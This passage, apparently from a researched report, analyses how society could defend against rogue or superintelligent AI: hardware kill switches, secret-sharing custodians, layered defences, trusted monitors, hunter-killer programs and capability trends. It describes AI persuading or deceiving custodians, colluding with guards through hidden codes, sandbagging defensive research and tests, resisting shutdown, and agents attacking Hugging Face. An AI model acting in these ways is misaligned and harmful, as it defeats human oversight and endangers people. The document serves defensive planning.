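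Gruetzemacher builds on the hypothesis by proposing conditions that infrastructure should meet before any AI escapes. Robots would work only if they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, and their hardware would enforce this so that software could not override it. Large power stations and networks would keep a physical shutdown operated by hand, and two people would have to be present to restart them. If each authorisation lasted a week, a rogue AI that seized a factory would lose the use of its robots within a week unless it could obtain new authorisations.

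Gruetzemacher thinks experts would need to list all such conditions, and is unsure which organisation could manage the work. Many of the measures would have little effect if only some countries adopted them. He warns governments against designing the measures only for human attackers, because those that would stop a criminal gang might not stop an advanced AI.

### Persuading the people who hold the keys

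An AI that can't break a cipher can try to persuade the people who use it. Security engineers call an indirect route around a defence a side channel, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat humans as one. They think an AI could never be sure of persuading someone, and that each attempt would risk exposing it. They therefore suggest requiring several people's approval for important actions, or dividing a secret among several people.

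Dividing a secret can be simple. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. Three custodians receive the digits 4, 8 and 5, which add up to 17, and the last digit of the total is the secret. Two custodians who pool their digits learn nothing about the secret, because the third digit could be anything, so an AI would have to persuade all three to reveal theirs.

Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each of three custodians. If their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. But if the same message works either on all of them or on none, the chance is 30 per cent, and the two extra custodians add no protection. Even a one in ten chance that their decisions are linked in this way would double the overall figure to about 5.4 per cent.

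The custodians might well think alike, since they probably have similar training and follow the same rules. An AI could fake an emergency in which the rules require them to release the secret, and three conscientious people would then make the same mistake. Custodians who work for different organisations and check the facts separately would be harder to deceive all at once. They shouldn't all rely on the same AI system for their information.

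It also matters whether the custodians report suspicious requests. An AI that could quietly approach 25 separate groups of three would have about an even chance of succeeding with at least one. But if each custodian who refuses has an 80 per cent chance of reporting the request, and custodians decide independently, approaching all three members of one group would set off an alarm about 91 per cent of the time.

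Nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. In informal experiments more than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked several guards into releasing him, though others refused. If a human can sometimes do this, a more persuasive AI might do it more often.

Such an advantage matters more when several people must agree, because the chances of persuading each of them are multiplied together. If a skilled human had a 10 per cent chance of persuading each custodian, the chance of persuading all three would be 0.1 per cent. An AI three times as likely to persuade each custodian would have the 2.7 per cent chance calculated above, 27 times the human's.

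Custodians would have good reason to refuse, since releasing a secret code might end their careers. They can also train for the situation and consult colleagues. Still, trusting any one person with a critical control would be unwise, however sensible that person is.

### Defensive acceleration

The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants society to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, an approach he called defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared humanity to a traveller at a fork in the road with a bear close behind, for whom both standing still and taking the wrong road are dangerous.

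Buterin fears that AI will kill everyone, and that someone will use it to build a world dictatorship. A single powerful authority might prevent extinction by becoming such a dictatorship. He favours defensive technologies because many people can use them without handing power to such an authority.

He divides defence into biological, physical, cyber and information defence. He separates cyber from information defence because people readily agree that emptying someone else's bank account is an attack, but often disagree about which messages are misleading. Nobody has measured the offence-defence balance across all four domains, so the second column of this table is a judgement based on limited evidence.

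| Domain | Which side has the advantage now? | A protective measure | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological** | Attack | Air filters and germicidal lamps in shared buildings | On sale, but most buildings lack them |
| **Cyber** | Attack, where systems are poorly maintained | Limiting which passwords and keys each program can read | Ready, but companies often apply it late |
| **Physical** | Defence, for equipment that people can run by hand | Manual shutdown, with two people needed to restart | Proven in some industries, but not required everywhere |
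| **Information** | Unclear | Approval by several people who check separately | Common in banking, rare elsewhere |

A new disease can spread around the world in weeks, while even the first Covid vaccines, which Buterin considers a triumph, took most of a year. Filters and lamps work before anyone has identified the disease. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, blocking 70 per cent of transmission reduces this to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. If an engineered disease spread from each person to ten others, stopping it would require blocking more than 90 per cent. Filters also do nothing against a disease that spreads by touch or through food.

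In computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw, but defenders can inspect their own software first and fix a flaw for good. Their safety depends largely on whether they do. Mint's opinion column *Agentic AI can be given access to digital public infrastructure* (2026) reports that Hugging Face strengthened its systems after the July attack. It stopped programs from reading the credentials of the machines they ran on, replaced every access token and rebuilt the compromised groups of servers from scratch. It could have taken these steps before the attack. The column adds that engineers designed the connections between digital services for humans and human-written programs, and didn't expect swarms of AI agents to use them.

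The best example of a successful defence comes from physical infrastructure. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the network. Workers drove to the substations and restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand. This defence works only where equipment still has manual controls and staff know how to use them. It doesn't help against weapons, which are much easier to use than to stop.

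*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that an AI could break the whole defence by winning in one sufficiently important domain. If the defences in each of the four domains had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be only about 66 per cent. The post also points out that defensive AI has to obey the law, while a hostile AI can ignore it. For instance, a defender may need a court's permission to search a stranger's computer.

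### Buterin and Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superintelligent systems, wrongly believes they are aligned, and persuades the government to trust them. The systems eventually kill humanity with a biological weapon.

Buterin replied in July 2025. He accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument but doubted that humans would be so helpless at the end, because the AI's biological weapons, hacking and persuasion might all fail. He argued that a world able to build the scenario's advanced factories by 2030 could also fit its buildings with sensors, lamps and filters, and that the second strongest AI could install them if the strongest was hostile.

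Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered many of Buterin's points individually. He agreed that a real conflict might be messier than the one he had written, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence. Like Buterin, he opposed relying on a single dominant AI. But he thought the situation would be grim once a deceptive superintelligence had won the trust of its developer and the government.

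They disagreed partly about what kind of defence to build. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, because a system built to hunt every threat could itself fall under a hostile AI's control. Kokotajlo would like that too, but thinks it isn't always possible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody could wear body armour all day. For superintelligence, he thinks it matters most that the most powerful AI systems at any time are aligned, while weaker, misaligned ones might be tolerable.

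Kokotajlo also doubted that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist, because companies that took the time to align their systems would fall behind. He feared that a six-month gap would be too large. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a hostile AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so friendly systems six months behind could still be useful. Buterin himself had explained in the 80,000 Hours interview why leads may grow. If two AI systems double in power every year, one that starts 25 per cent ahead stays 25 per cent ahead, but the gap widens if more powerful systems also grow faster.

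Another objection is that AI systems would build the defences. The commenter abramdemski argued that if all the best systems worked together against humanity, they could avoid developing any technology that might stop them, or develop it badly. Kokotajlo agreed and thought people might not notice. The systems could run an impressive programme of defensive research and leave out only the projects that would work. Humans would see some odd priorities, but probably wouldn't agree that these were evidence of hostility.

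Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff test the AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea on the experts' list, that would be a warning sign, and the company could retrain it. Kokotajlo compared this with outsiders telling OpenAI how to govern itself. Experts could list ten good reforms, and OpenAI could ignore all of them without anyone being able to prove bad faith. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few outsiders have over a company. Kokotajlo accepted that the test would be more useful if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but in his scenario its leaders don't.

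Humans can already install filters and manual switches, store food, and check that these defences work, all without a superintelligence's help. They may be unable to check a vaccine or a security program that only a superintelligence understands. This weakens the case for postponing defensive work until AI can do it better.

Building defences early depends on people choosing to do it. On Kokotajlo's page, Yudkowsky challenged the hope that defensive AI would stay ahead. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions caused by other AI systems, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in preventive defences.

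### Four layers of defence

According to the Hungarian news site Origo, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend four layers of defence because they don't think any one kind is enough. Alignment should give AI systems acceptable goals, and control should limit what they can do if alignment fails, for example by keeping them off the open internet and monitoring them. Active defence uses AI to spot and repel attacks on companies and infrastructure. Recovery plans prepare people to restore essential services after an attack succeeds.

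Kapoor and Narayanan explain the thinking behind the second layer in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. AI safety researchers have mostly treated this year's incidents as failures of alignment, while security specialists have blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups are partly right. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but better methods will be necessary as agents improve. They want more research, tools that companies can easily adopt, and changes within companies to make sure those tools are used. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

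An attacker has to get past every layer to do lasting harm, so layers reduce risk in the same way as independent custodians. If four layers each had a 20 per cent chance of failing, and failed independently, all four would fail together 0.16 per cent of the time. But the layers aren't fully independent. A company that used the same AI model to monitor its agents and to repel intruders could lose two layers through one flaw in the model.

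How much the layers would help also depends on how capable AI becomes. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, disputes that control without alignment is sufficient. It also rejects what it takes to be their view, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Ordinary layers of security may be enough if AI remains roughly as limited as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, but if superintelligence arrives, defence would have to rely much more on the alignment layer.

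Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. People who disagree about superintelligence can still support resilience, because measures such as backup power are useful after a storm as well as after an AI attack. Governments have nevertheless been reluctant to pay for it, because voters rarely reward them for preventing a disaster. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also discusses this reluctance.

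### Surviving a shutdown

A country that shuts down its own networks or electricity to contain an AI needs to keep its people alive until it can restore service. In the previous section's example, officials needed to be at least 10 per cent sure that an attack was real before ordering a shutdown that would kill one million people. If preparations reduced the deaths to 200,000, officials would need to be only 2 per cent sure and could act much earlier.

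Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after disasters that destroy crops or block trade. He writes that no country has acted on their findings. A basic store of grain would be cheap. A month's wheat for one person (18 kilograms, at 0.6 kilograms a day) would cost about $5 plus storage, assuming a price of $300 a tonne.

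Distribution would be harder. Mills and bakeries would need fuel to turn wheat into bread, drivers would need to know where to deliver, and shops would have to manage without card payments and computerised ordering. A country could prepare by storing ready-to-eat food near towns and giving local officials printed delivery plans.

Medicine is harder because many drugs expire, some need refrigeration, and patients on ventilators can die within minutes of losing power. Hospitals could hold larger stocks of drugs and use the oldest first so little is wasted, but they would also need generators and enough fuel. Gruetzemacher leaves most of these problems to future research. He notes that losing the gas supply could be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter.

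Restarting a power grid takes skill. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start up, so operators must start with the few that don't, then reconnect the network section by section while keeping supply and demand in balance. If the instructions are stored only on computers that are switched off, or if nobody knows how to restart the grid without the AI, a shutdown meant to last two days could last for weeks.

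Organisations need to keep offline copies of essential information deliberately, so that recovery doesn't depend on luck. When malicious software wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers in 2017, it recovered a vital part of its network records from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect the machine that held them.

Human skills need similar care, because people forget what they don't practise. The United States Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping them, partly because of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. If an electricity company needs 200 people who can run its network by hand, and each practises five days a year, that takes 1,000 working days, or between four and five full-time jobs. The company would have to do some of this practice on real equipment with the AI disconnected,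 since a simulation might not reveal that someone had removed a manual switch.

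## Would humans have to rely on AI to defend them against AI?

People already use AI to defend themselves against AI, as Hugging Face did in July. Its staff understood their tools and could have switched them off. Against a far more capable AI, people might need AI defenders as capable as the attacker, and would then need some protection from those defenders too.

### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

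Carlsmith examines the hypothesis that only a superintelligent AI agent can stop another one from having a decisive strategic advantage. If this is true, manual switches, good security and weaker AI would not be enough against a superintelligence. People would have to build more superintelligent agents and rely on them to hold back the first. This defence would fail if all the agents cooperated, because together they could take over.

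The main reason to think humans would have to rely on AI for defence is that they may neither foresee a superintelligence's strategies nor recognise them in time. Careful checking is also slow and expensive. Suppose reviewers can check only one in every 1,000 of an AI's actions, and the AI needs five actions to escape. There is a 99.5 per cent chance that they check none of the five. If it needed 1,000 actions, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one, but the AI might finish before anyone reacted.

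Carlsmith accepts that people would need superhuman help, but thinks it could come from something other than a superintelligent agent. Large numbers of slightly weaker AI systems might be enough, particularly if people could trust them and gave them plenty of computing power. An AI could be much better than any human at finding flaws in software without being able to plan a takeover, and programs with no goals of their own could do some of the work. People can also use technology they can check themselves, such as a physical lock. A defender may need less ability than an attacker, because recognising an attack under way is easier than foreseeing every possible attack.

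Even if only superintelligent agents could defend humans against AI, they might be unable to conspire. Agents with no private way to communicate would each have to guess when the others would act. None of this disproves the hypothesis, but people have several chances to avoid depending on a superintelligent guardian.

### Friendly systems that have to ask permission

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that even if people managed to build good artificial general intelligence (AGI), it would often fail to stop a bad AGI. AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that humans can. Attacking may be easier than defending, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Defence may also require preventing bad AGIs from appearing in the first place,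 which a system that only responds to attacks cannot do.

Suppose a friendly AI discovers that a rogue AI is running on 10,000 computers in 40 countries. It could perhaps remove the rogue AI within an hour by breaking into those computers, but in most countries that would be a crime. It therefore has to get permission from the owners or from 40 governments, a constraint the rogue AI ignores. If people let the friendly AI act without permission, they have to trust that it has identified the right target and will leave afterwards. The safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's investigation in July created the same problem on a smaller scale.

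Byrnes lists further advantages of an out-of-control AGI in another text, which a reader named Max Ra quotes on the AI Alignment Forum. It can steal, lie and cause blackouts, and it doesn't have to reconcile people who want different things. Max Ra objects that people would be very hostile to any AI that cheated or stole, or that nobody had verified as good. A friendly AI could get money, electricity and police help by asking. This is a real advantage, but only once people know which AI is friendly. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

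Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks only extreme measures might:

- Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI.
- Developers could build friendly AGIs that would not let people correct them or switch them off, and have these fight the bad ones.
- After an AGI had caused a catastrophe, the world could build an enormous defence system against all AGIs.

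He considers each of these unlikely. Safe and powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people would hesitate to use it aggressively, and a small mistake could be disastrous. Building defenders that nobody can switch off would also mean giving up human control to protect humans. If the developers got the defenders' goals slightly wrong, nobody could correct the error.

### Many powerful AI systems at once

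The law might restrict a defensive AI differently depending on whom it worked for. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes five roles such an AI could take.

| Role | What the AI could lawfully do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security company** | Protect its clients' own systems | It could do little about attackers elsewhere |
| **Police** | Act within the country once an AI had broken the law | It could not stop a takeover that was legal or came from abroad |
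| **Army** | Act abroad under the laws of war | Other countries might treat this as an attack |
| **Security service** | Act secretly, at home or abroad | Discovery could start a conflict |
| **Sovereign** | Do anything the constitution allows | Politicians might no longer control it |

An AI that gained power by persuading voters and buying companies might break no law until it was too strong to stop. The owner of a dangerous AI could also obstruct efforts to stop it, either because they wanted it to take over, thinking it would govern better, or because they didn't believe it was dangerous. A defender would then need authority over the owner as well as the AI.

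Otto Barten and Sammy Martin base their essay on scenarios rather than data, and they wrote part of it with AI. They conclude that the offence-defence balance is uncertain, so humanity could be in danger even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

The researcher Seth Herd is more pessimistic. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd imagines many groups owning obedient AGIs that can improve themselves. Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, unlike Salib and Goldstein's repeated trading. In Herd's view, whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while its AI grows exponentially more capable.

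An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such an attacker could pull ahead. Suppose eleven groups start with equally powerful AI. Ten use half their computing power for ordinary work, and their AI doubles in power every two months. The eleventh hides and uses all its computing power for growth, so its AI doubles every month. After three months, its AI is less than three times as powerful as any one rival's, and the ten together could easily defeat it. It overtakes the ten combined in the seventh month, and after a year it is more than six times as powerful as all of them combined.

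On these numbers, the defenders win if they find the attacker within half a year and join forces. The attacker also needs chips and electricity to grow, which are hard to hide in large amounts. But an AI that grew mainly by improving its own software would be harder to notice, and rivals might waste months suspecting each other.

A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that stopping everyone else from taking over the world may be much easier than taking it over oneself. If so, one group could protect everyone without ruling them. But it would still need to be able to find and stop a hidden AGI anywhere, and other countries would have only its promise to go no further.

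Herd also commented on Barten and Martin's essay. He thinks the kind of defences they discuss could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people. These defences would therefore provide months or years of safety, which he thinks could be crucial. Barten replied that people disagree about how powerful AI will become and how it might attack, so they should prepare for both a world where attackers win and one where defenders do.

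### Programs that hunt or starve a rogue AI

If a rogue AI spread around the world, people might use other programs to fight it. Vermeer assessed two such tools, neither of which exists yet, alongside nuclear electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns.

A hunter-killer AI would spread from computer to computer, find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Digital vermin, an idea Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would compete with the rogue AI for computers instead of searching for it. They would copy themselves onto every machine they could reach and keep the processors busy with useless calculations. Criminals already do something similar when they secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

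Both tools would need to be very good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they would be, because a rogue AI that had spread so widely would presumably have the same skill. Digital vermin would also have to rewrite their own code fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them, and it is uncertain whether they could.

Ideally, the vermin would contain a kill switch so that people could remove them after the emergency. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, because the rogue AI might find and use it, and people might care more about stopping the AI than about cleaning up afterwards. Even with a switch, the vermin could escape control. If they kept rewriting themselves, a few copies might accidentally lose the switch, so they would survive when people used it and could then multiply.

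A hunter-killer AI has to defeat a rogue AI while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that this may be impossible, because the restrictions that keep the hunter-killer safe could also make it too weak. Its advantage would be computing power, since people could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could steal.

In 2003, someone released a much simpler hunter, a computer worm called Welchia. It broke into Windows machines, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both worms used. Welchia produced so much traffic that it overloaded networks and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, which was too late to prevent the damage. Welchia had no harmful goal and could not rewrite itself, so any program that spreads through computers without their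 owners' consent could cause similar harm.

Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative. He suggests that people could release them first and restrict the internet afterwards to hinder any surviving copies of the rogue AI. Shutting down the internet first could cut the tools off from the data centres that gave them their advantage.

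### Can people trust AI defenders?

An AI defender might miss an attack, or it might recognise the attack and let it through. Both dangers are greater if the defender and the attacker were trained the same way. They may have the same blind spots, and if training gave one a dangerous goal, the other may well have it too. In July, hundreds of agents joined one another in attacking Hugging Face, and nearly all of them were running on the same research model.

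Carlsmith calls an AI "trusted" if people can assume that it isn't secretly working against their safety measures, perhaps because it is too weak to plan this. He is fairly hopeful about using large numbers of trusted systems to watch a more capable one. If the guards are untrusted, people have to stop them from conspiring with the AI they watch. People can limit how the two communicate and have trusted reviewers check some of the guards' decisions. They can also reword the AI's messages before the guards read them, which would disrupt a hidden code.

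People can also test guards with fake attacks. Suppose a disloyal guard lets through one attack in ten and can't tell fake attacks from real ones. After 50 fake attacks, there is about a 99.5 per cent chance that it has let at least one through. It could lower that chance by reporting nearly every attack, but then it would be of little use to the attacker.

But a superintelligent guard might recognise the fakes, and might find ways to conspire that people had never considered. Carlsmith therefore calls this "an extremely dicey game". Tests in which AI tries to break through a defence have a related weakness, because a disloyal AI could deliberately fail.

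Distrust would also make it harder for officials to respond to an emergency. If the advisers in the RAND exercise by Smith and colleagues could analyse the attack only with AI systems whose answers they couldn't check, those systems could largely determine the government's response. A disloyal AI defender might be able to undermine the defence just by blaming China for the attack.

Using AI from several developers would reduce the risk that all the defending systems fail together, but whether it makes people safer depends on what one disloyal system can do alone. Suppose five developers each supply one defender, and each defender independently has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal. The chance that all five are disloyal is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal is 41 per cent. If a single disloyal defender can let an attacker in, five defenders are therefore more dangerous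 than one. If three of the five must agree before anyone is let in, the risk falls to about 0.9 per cent.

The true risk would be higher because developers train their systems on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire from one another. Having more developers therefore helps most when their systems check each other and none can act alone.

### Tools without goals

People could also avoid using agents as defenders. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls for AI built for a single defensive task. Such a system would learn what normal activity looks like and flag or block anything unusual. Banks already use programs like this to stop fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri proposes using similar programs to monitor power grids for tampering and to help DNA laboratories refuse orders for dangerous sequences. He wants the government to test the programs and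 help small utilities, schools and local authorities use them.

A program that only screens DNA orders has no plans for an attacker to exploit and no goals that could turn it against its users, but it can still make mistakes. If a monitor checks ten million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise 1,000 false alarms daily. Staff can't investigate them all, but if the monitor acts automatically, an attacker could trick it into shutting down the substation it is meant to protect. Nouri himself warns that defensive AI needs protection against tampering because it would sit deep inside essential infrastructure. A monitor may also miss an attack that resembles normal activity, and a superintelligence would try to disguise its attack that way.

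Bengio has a more ambitious version of this idea. He wrote in 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, and would be like a scientist who explains the world without acting in it. If his non-profit LawZero succeeds in building such a system, people could ask it how likely another AI's planned action was to cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was above a set limit.

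This would let people use great intelligence without giving it aims of its own. But someone would have to act on the answers quickly enough to matter. If another program did this automatically, the whole system would start to resemble an agent. Bengio cites Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that made a language model with little or no agency pursue goals, as an early example of how easily this can happen. He also concedes that knowing how to build safe AI doesn't stop others from building dangerous AI.

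A third approach keeps the agent but gives it the single goal of deferring to human control. Wilbin describes this research programme by Max Harms, who would train AI to accept shutdown and give up power when people ask, without teaching it any other values. Harms thinks even a well-meant goal, such as making the world good, gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off. Byrnes's proposed defender is almost the opposite, because it would protect people whether or not they approved. An obedient defender would be easier to correct, but it would also obey a dictator.

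Narrow tools are the safest choice for routine monitoring of networks and laboratories. If researchers can build a system without goals, it could check the plans of more capable agents. Neither can pursue an intelligent opponent across the world. People most need a powerful defender for jobs like this, where they also have the least reason to trust it.

### Who would command the defence?

A defence that could stop any AI would also protect people from human enemies. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that such a defence would defeat an obedient superintelligence controlled by a criminal, a hostile state or a company that wanted to seize power. It would also make powerful open-weight models much less dangerous.

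But whoever commanded such a defence could also stop everyone else's AI, including systems that other countries, newspapers or opposition parties relied on. A government could call a rival's AI "rogue" and shut it down. If the evidence was secret or too technical for judges to understand, courts could not easily overrule the decision. Buterin prefers protecting people to hunting threats, partly because of this danger.

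The defence would also need a great deal of information. A hunter-killer would have to enter private computers, and a system that looked for hidden AI would have to monitor who was using large amounts of computing power. Monitoring a few hundred large data centres would reveal little about ordinary people. But if better algorithms allowed dangerous AI to run on home computers, the defender might have to search those too, and could then read almost anything. A modest inspection scheme could therefore become mass surveillance without anyone having planned it.

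People who feared the defending AI might even help the rogue AI defeat it, especially if they had never agreed to the defence or if it served only one country.

Bengio proposes avoiding this concentration of power with a network of non-profit laboratories under public oversight in several countries. If one of them lost control of its AI, or a government misused it, the others could respond. This is better than letting one company or country own the only defence, but every laboratory is another place from which a dangerous AI could escape or be stolen. The laboratories would also have to keep some of their methods secret from attackers, which would make public oversight harder.

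Governments could limit the danger further by giving the defender a narrow task and making its authority expire unless several countries renewed it. They could also require one body to identify a threat and another to approve the response. Each of these rules would slow the defence, as Byrnes would point out. Governments could let the defender act immediately when an action is easy to undo, such as isolating one data centre for an hour, and review the decision afterwards. But delaying a worldwide hunt through private computers may be less dangerous than having a defender that needs nobody's consent.

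### Have people who depend on AI defenders kept the ability to defend themselves?

The answer depends on whether people could switch off the AI that defends them and still be safe. If an AI finds a flaw in a bank's software and engineers repair it, the bank remains safer after they switch the AI off. The same is true if an AI designs a better lock or a cheaper air filter that people can test for themselves. In these cases AI has improved people's ability to defend themselves, much as other tools do.

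If a city's water supply is safe only while an AI repels constant attacks, people can't dismiss that AI without a replacement. They may still be able to switch if several developers offer one and engineers can run the pumps by hand during the change. The city could test this by turning the defender off for a day each year, at a time it chose. If it didn't dare to, that would show it depended on the defender completely.

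If Carlsmith's hypothesis is true, people facing a superintelligence would have no such choice. Their safety would depend on the motives of another superintelligence, which they could not overpower if those motives were bad. They might live well under its protection, and accepting it could be better than facing the attacker alone, but they could no longer defend themselves. Unlike a small country that relies on an ally, they could not find another protector or rearm unless the defender let them.

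## Can defences be built as fast as AI improves?

Defenders can probably keep up with AI where defence means updating software. But replacing equipment or retraining staff across a whole country takes years, and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Such programmes therefore have to work against AI systems that do not exist when the work begins.

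### How fast is AI improving?

The most widely cited measure of AI improvement is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR tests AI systems on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which they succeed half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and has grown faster since. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-5 could do tasks of about three hours in August 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about twelve hours six months later.

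The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain, because METR's range for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. To measure an AI system's limit, testers need tasks that it fails, and they were running out of them. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of these. Claude Mythos Preview's result of about 16 hours in the spring was at the edge of what the tasks could measure.

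In November, METR added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI hacking ability in a similar way, but with an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models beat the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview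 solved all six every time.

AISI also tests whether AI can carry out a long attack on a simulated company network. One attack has 32 steps, and Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the difference. But the newer version also completed an attack on a second network, which no earlier model had done. The networks were small and undefended, and the AI started with access to them, so these results don't show how often it would succeed against a real company. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can sometimes break into a company that is defending itself.

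### What happens during a 24-month programme?

Suppose a government gives electricity companies 24 months to secure their control systems. How much AI improves over that period depends heavily on its doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 4-fold |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 4 months in the first year, 2 months in the second | 9 | 512-fold |

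The seven-month row matches METR's long-run trend, and the four-month row is close to recent estimates. The other two rows illustrate slower and accelerating progress.

Some defences will take longer still. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, may need five years to build an AI-powered national cyber defence. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from one week to more than 600 years of work in that time. This is not a forecast, but it shows that GCHQ can't design its system around the AI available when it starts.

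A time horizon 64 times as long doesn't make an AI 64 times as dangerous. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If its time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate grows from 16 hours to 1,024, its chance of completing an attack changes as follows:

| Time the attack would take a skilled person | With a 16-hour horizon | With a 1,024-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
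| 1 hour | 96% | 99.9% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 97% |
| 2,000 hours (about a year's work) | Almost zero | 26% |

The same improvement hardly changes the shortest attack's chance of success, makes the week-long one about five times as likely to succeed, and brings a year-long attack within reach. Defenders therefore need to know which attacks are only just too long for current AI. Other barriers, such as manual switches, don't weaken as AI's time horizon grows.

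Real attacks also differ from METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that software scores the tasks automatically, no other agents get in the way, and mistakes usually have no consequences. An intruder faces people who respond to it, and one mistake can reveal it. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will threaten people. That seems too strong, because AISI found a similar rate of growth on different tasks, but his objections are good reasons not to read the chart as a measure of danger.

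### How long do repairs take?

England's public hospitals show how slowly organisations can replace old systems. In 2014 the government told the trusts that run them to make plans to move off outdated software such as Windows XP by April 2015. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in the versions of Windows it still supported. Two months later, a computer worm called WannaCry exploited the flaw and disrupted at least a third of the trusts. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

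Microsoft's fix had been available to the hospitals for two months, about half the length of one recent doubling. Some were still using Windows XP 25 months after the deadline for replacing it, slightly longer than the programme in the example above. This was partly because old software ran inside medical equipment, which hospitals couldn't simply update themselves. Power stations and water companies have similar problems with machines they expect to use for decades.

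### Adaptation buffers

A new ability usually appears first in a few expensive AI models and becomes widely available later. Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", because it gives people limited time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), argued that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that societies should also reduce the harm a given ability does once it has spread.

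The buffer ends because an ability gets cheaper to copy. The best model costs more to train each year, but Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that something that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a powerful gaming laptop a couple of years later. Permanently keeping a dangerous ability from everyone would therefore require monitoring smaller and smaller computers, which she thinks would be invasive and ineffective.

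The buffer between the best models and open-weight models is now short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag by about four months. In July AISI put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

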